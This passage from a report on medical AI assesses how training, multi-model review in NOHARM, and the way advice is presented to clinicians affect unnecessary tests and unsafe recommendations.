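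Schmidgall and colleagues nearly doubled the share of consultations with the right investigations, while the share with a wrong one did not change. This is a better outcome than in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where training on positive points made a 2024 model's answers more complete but less relevant. However, Schmidgall and colleagues' measure only records whether a plan contained anything inappropriate, so it would miss an increase from one needless test to three.

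The result is also relevant to whether models order unnecessary tests because they lack information. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per conversation with the psychiatrists, compared with 8 for the original, and learned much more about the patients' medical history. If missing information were the main cause of unnecessary tests, the trained model should have ordered fewer. But the grading also penalised incomplete work, which could have led the model to order more tests and cancelled out the benefit of the extra information.

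Training had a larger effect on dangerous errors. In 256 simulated conversations designed to provoke mistakes, the model recommended a treatment that was unsafe for the patient in 6.2% of cases before training and 0.8% after. The rate at which it failed to send patients in a crisis to urgent care fell from 30.5% to 12.9%. An automated grader scored these conversations, and in the main experiment it had favoured the trained model more strongly than the psychiatrists did. Still, the larger effect suggests that training reduces the errors the grading penalises. Developers who want fewer needless blood tests will probably have to deduct points for them, with safeguards so that the penalty doesn't discourage needed care.

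### Review by a second and third model

A hospital can also have one model check another's plan. In the December 2025 version of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had one model, the "Advisor", write a plan, then instructed one or two more models, the "Guardians", to revise it to prevent harm.

Review made the plans safer. Combinations of models, some of which included models from 2024, were more likely than single models to rank in the top quarter for Safety (odds ratio 5.9). The five best three-model combinations scored 8.0 percentage points higher on Safety than the five best single models, and 4.9 points higher than the five best pairs. Only 31 of the 176 systems were single models, so the combinations had more chances to produce a high score by luck.

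The effect on uncertain recommendations was smaller. The researchers scored each three-model combination for diversity, from 1 for three copies of the same model to 3 for three models from three companies. An increase from 1 to 3 was associated with gains of about 10 points in Safety, 5 in Completeness and 5 in Restraint. However, the gain in Restraint was barely statistically significant, and some of the models were from 2024. If a plan had six appropriate actions and four uncertain ones, a 5-point gain in Restraint would remove about one of the four.

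Restraint usually falls as Completeness rises, so an improvement in both suggests that a different model can remove some doubtful items without removing needed ones. Three copies of one model are less useful, presumably because they have the same tendencies. If all three tend to add a thyroid test, none of them will remove it.

The best combination started with a plan from Llama 4 Scout, which had the lowest Restraint of any single model (44.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the safest single model, revised the plan, and then LiSA, the most complete, revised it again. The combination may have done well because a long first list gives the reviewers more to choose from, but it was the best of many combinations, so the order may not matter.

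The Guardians' instructions were about harm, and NOHARM counts a needless blood test as little or no harm. A reviewer told to remove any item that would not help the patient might cut more unnecessary recommendations. It might also remove too much, since Safety in NOHARM is highest at intermediate levels of Restraint.

### Changing how clinicians receive the advice

Hospitals and clinics can also reduce unnecessary care by changing how they present a model's advice. Researchers have tested a few ways of presenting it, mostly with old models.

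Having clinicians write a plan before seeing the model's may reduce unnecessary recommendations. In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers drafted their plans first, and advice from GPT-4, an old model, then raised the number of tests for three conditions by only 3%. The study had no comparison group that started from GPT-4's plan, so it does not show that drafting first kept the increase small.

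When the clinician drafts a plan first, a model that can see the draft tends to repeat its suggestions. A clinic could avoid this by having the model write its own plan without seeing the clinician's, then showing the clinician only the differences. In the office worker's case, if the model recommended an MRI that the doctor had left out, the doctor would see it as a disagreement to settle.

A second choice is to limit how often the model comments. The Kenyan background check, which ran on GPT-4o from 2024, flagged only likely errors, and the old version of ChatGPT in the Wuhan experiment gave a single recommendation. These limits left little room for many extra recommendations, which may help explain why neither system clearly led to more unnecessary care. However, neither study compared its system with a full plan from the same model.

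Clinics could also give the model the patient's earlier results. This should help most with the routine blood panel, since the model needs those results to determine which of the panel's tests are due. The closest evidence comes from Nigeria, where giving GPT-4, an old model, the doctors' notes instead of the health workers' notes prevented only about one in seven of its unhelpful test suggestions.

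Another proposal is to require the model to justify every order by stating what question the test answers, which result would change the treatment, and how. None of the studies described here tested this. The camera examination for the man with anaemia meets this requirement, since finding a cancer would lead to surgery. A thyroid test for the office worker does not, because no result would change how her doctor treats a strained back.

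The risk is that a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any recommendation. Its reason for a thyroid test could be that an underactive thyroid sometimes causes muscle aches. This is true, and a busy doctor might find the test more convincing with the reason than without it. Asking for a probability as well would make the reason easier to challenge. In the earlier example of a blood test for spinal infection, testing was worthwhile only if the probability of infection was above 2.4%. If a model recommended the test but put the office worker's risk at 1%, software could flag the contradiction before the doctor saw the plan.

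A trial could randomly assign doctors to see the same model's plans with or without a reason for each item, and a panel could rate whether each item the doctors ordered was necessary. Some of the patients should need an expensive test, so that the trial could detect whether requiring reasons also reduces needed care. The researchers should record how long the doctors take, because each item would add an explanation to read.
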